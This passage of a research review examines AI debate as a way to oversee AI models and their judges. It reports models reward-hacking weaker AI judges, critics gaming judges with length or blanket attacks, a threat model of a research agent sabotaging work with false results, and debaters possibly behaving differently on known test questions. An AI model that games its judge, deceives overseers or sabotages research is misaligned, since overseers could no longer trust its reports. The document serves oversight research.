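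Training requires so many verdicts that developers often use another AI model as the judge. The system in training can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. The researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge read the model's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a short attack on the solution, written by the same model acting as a critic. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the model earned 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

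Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge approved more and more solutions. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak is more useful than the extra two points, because developers without correct answers to compare against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

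The critic also exploited the judge by writing at length, which won it almost every debate in early trials without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues then limited the critic to 50–150 words, although this may stop it from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will usually go wrong in this way unless something restricts the players.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic doesn't need to be honest. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. In their plan, people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but do not judge individual answers.

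The judge's verdicts can get worse while the system's answers get better. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics with a smaller Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every version, and it rose further with a critic than without one. But in the version with the longest debates, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack everything harshly. The solver apparently still had an incentive to give the best answer it could. The researchers ran each version only once, and they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts.

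A successful training run therefore doesn't show that its debates would help readers. Someone reading the later debates in this experiment would have seen fierce attacks on both right and wrong solutions.

Other experiments suggest that the critic helps mainly by stopping the solver from exploiting the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by selecting among up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming questions. Selecting the attempts that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy only when there was no critic. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, consultancy got worse as the agents grew stronger, while debate held steady. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of an image. Once the researchers trained the judges too, consultancy did about as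 well as debate. Some of the protection may therefore be available without a debate.

Theory gives another reason for caution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) concludes that unreliable feedback from the judge can disproportionately reduce a system's accuracy, and that cooperating agents can sometimes teach better than opposing ones.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

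A critic helps only if it can tell the judge something useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and then, as the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

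In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these two pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking varied together across the five pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

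Kenton and colleagues found that a critic can identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

All of these judges were AI models, but human supervisors could also leave the checking to the critic. They might then feel surer of an answer because the critic had examined it, without knowing how well it had done so.

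In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Longer debates would take more of a human judge's time. They could also raise confidence more than accuracy, if people respond to them as they do to extra facts in sports forecasts. Rebuttals may still be useful in training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, adding a rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

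### A safety case that depends on human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

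1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent's error rate stays low in use, because developers keep training it through debate.
4. The few errors that remain cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

The claim that debaters who play well will give correct answers depends on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous debate in which the debaters raise every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge rules at the end of every line of dispute. Nobody could run this debate, but a real one that follows a single line should reach the same result if both debaters are skilled. That result will be correct only if the rulings are sound. An AI model that imitates people would make the rulings, so their argument assumes that people make few systematic errors and that the model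 imitates them faithfully.

Errors that most judges share matter more than random errors, which largely cancel out over a long training run. Buhl and colleagues propose running trial debates to look for these shared errors. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. It is also unclear how low the rate of systematic error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

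The experiments with human judges described earlier only loosely resemble these trials. The judges recruited by Carro and colleagues ruled on whole debates, while the safety case requires rulings on small questions that the debaters have isolated. Their 58% accuracy on whole debates is weak evidence of how often people would be right about those questions. Because the safety case depends on the judges' error rate, judges' confidence in the trial debates would not support it unless they were also right.

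As a further check in the plan, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the agent's paper several times before anyone uses it. The developers accept the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose a false paper passes a single debate 30% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only about 0.2% of false papers will pass five debates, compared with 77% of sound ones. But if a false paper passes because it appeals to a bias that every judge shares, five debates may be no more likely to stop it than one.

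Judging a debate could at least take people little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much of a transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that a small part can be enough. Judges could then take more care over each ruling, or developers could assign more judges to it. But each ruling would also matter more, since the judge would inspect little else of the transcript.

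Critics doubt that debate can support such a case. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* objects that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from the practice of safety-critical industries, where a safety case helps engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. By that standard, a safety case built on debate should also cover what happens after a judge confidently accepts a false result, and how anyone would detect the mistake.

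### Letting confidence decide what passes

An organization could also ask judges how sure they are and accept only the answers that score above a threshold. The table applies a threshold of 85 to 1,000 judged answers, of which 613 are right, as in the pooled results of Carro and colleagues. It then changes the assumptions about confidence:

| Judges' confidence | Answers passed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
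| As in the experiment | 276 | 207 | 69 |
| Unrelated to being right | 276 | 169 | 107 |
| Unrelated to being right, and higher overall | 400 | 245 | 155 |

The threshold helps somewhat. It passes 276 answers, and 38 fewer of them are wrong than if they had been chosen at random. But a quarter of them are still wrong, which is too many for any decision important enough to need a check. The threshold also holds back 724 answers, of which about 406 are right, and someone has to check these 724 another way or do without them.

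If confidence stopped tracking correctness, the organization wouldn't notice, because the same number of answers would pass and the judges would sound just as sure. If debates also made judges more confident in general, more answers would pass and the process might appear to be improving, even though the number of wrong answers accepted would more than double, from 69 to 155.

The result could be even worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, fewer than half of the most confident judges were right. At that rate, more than 138 of the 276 accepted answers would be wrong.

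These examples come from questions on which most judges were close to guessing before the debate. An organization checking an already accurate system would start with fewer wrong answers, but those might be the most convincing ones.

### Compared with a single persuasive adviser

Defenders of debate can reply that people who supervise capable AI systems will hear persuasive arguments in any case. If the alternative is consultancy, where one system defends its own answer, debate should be judged by whether adding an opponent leaves supervisors better off. The experiments with human judges mostly favor debate in this comparison. In the studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. On this evidence, the worry about false confidence is a reason to prefer debate to consultancy.

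But the adviser in both studies was wrong about half the time. An organization would more likely use a system that gives its best answer, a setup researchers call open consultancy. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser.

Experiments with AI judges partly answer this objection. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, and debate still did better in three of their five pairs. Kenton and colleagues also let the solver choose its answer, and training went better with a critic. These results make it more plausible that people would benefit too. But all the problems in these experiments had answers that a computer could check. Being able to verify a critic's objection helps a judge, and judges would lose that advantage in many of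 the disputes people most want help with.

### Debates as public assurance

False confidence may last longest among the public. Developers can discard a bad training run, and an organization can recheck an answer, but people who only watch a debate rarely learn whether the verdict was right. They may keep trusting the process after it has stopped working, especially since the mock trials showed that a procedure can make a verdict seem accurate whether or not it is.

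Debates used to train AI systems would be poor evidence to show the public. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. If a company published such debates to show how closely it examines its system, readers could start to doubt correct answers, or trust scrutiny that had little to do with the facts. A public debate has to inform its readers, so its designers would need to test how it affects them both when its verdict is right and when it is wrong, as the ED2D researchers did.

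### Remedies and the evidence for them

An overseer can start by recording what judges believe before the debate. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both did this, so they could count how many judges a debate moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Recording beliefs doesn't improve anyone's judgment by itself, and stating an opinion first might make people more attached to it. Neither experiment can test that, because every judge gave an answer beforehand. Carro and colleagues also found that debate raised accuracy about 4 points more for less confident judges than for more confident ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

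Mixing in questions whose answers the overseer already knows would show whether confident judges are right. The best evidence for this remedy comes from Jones and colleagues' single-adviser experiments, in which students learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they found out the right answers. Known errors might also keep people alert. According to the UK AISI's agenda, auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable material may struggle to stay attentive, and research is needed on how to prevent this. The main limitation is that questions with known answers may be easier than those an organization needs a debate to answer. A capable debater might also recognize the known questions and behave differently.

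Known answers also make it possible to reward judges for calibration. The Brier score penalizes judges for exaggerating their confidence, but a judge whom a debater has misled will sincerely report 90%. Rewarding calibration helps with that problem only if judges see their scores and learn from them. Rahman and colleagues used Brier scores to compare debate with consultancy, but that comparison doesn't test whether scoring makes judges better.

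Telling viewers that the debaters argued for assigned sides would correct a false impression, but related experiments suggest it may not change much. Warnings did not stop Brenner and colleagues' students from leaning toward the one side they had read, or protect readers from ED2D's wrong verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who already knew a manipulative technique by name were no better at resisting it. Giving people a task may work better than warning them, as it did when Brenner and colleagues had students rate the arguments they had not seen.

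Which side a model is assigned to defend may also affect who wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that without any special training, models would defend positions they did not hold, though less persuasively. That could help the correct answer win if the models believe it, and hurt its chances if they don't. The judges were AI models, so human viewers might not notice the difference in persuasiveness.

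Balancing the speaking order is easy and worth doing, although the direction of any bias is uncertain. The 2025 study found that AI judges could favor the second speaker, while Liu and colleagues' human judges did better when the true side spoke first. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's, then showed the speeches in both orders. This keeps the order from favoring one side across many debates, but each judge still reads the speeches in only one order. An overseer could show each order to a different judge and look more closely at debates where the judges disagree.

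Independent voting has better direct evidence behind it than group discussion. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, voting seemed to help a little, while discussion mostly made people more confident. But voting doesn't correct errors that most judges share.

Publishing how often the true side wins would let spectators decide how far to trust a verdict. If the true side wins about 80% of the time, an overseer needs roughly 250 debates with known answers to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, and another 250 for each additional type of question whose rate might differ. The estimate also goes out of date. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps of one training run, so a rate measured at the start would soon have been misleading.
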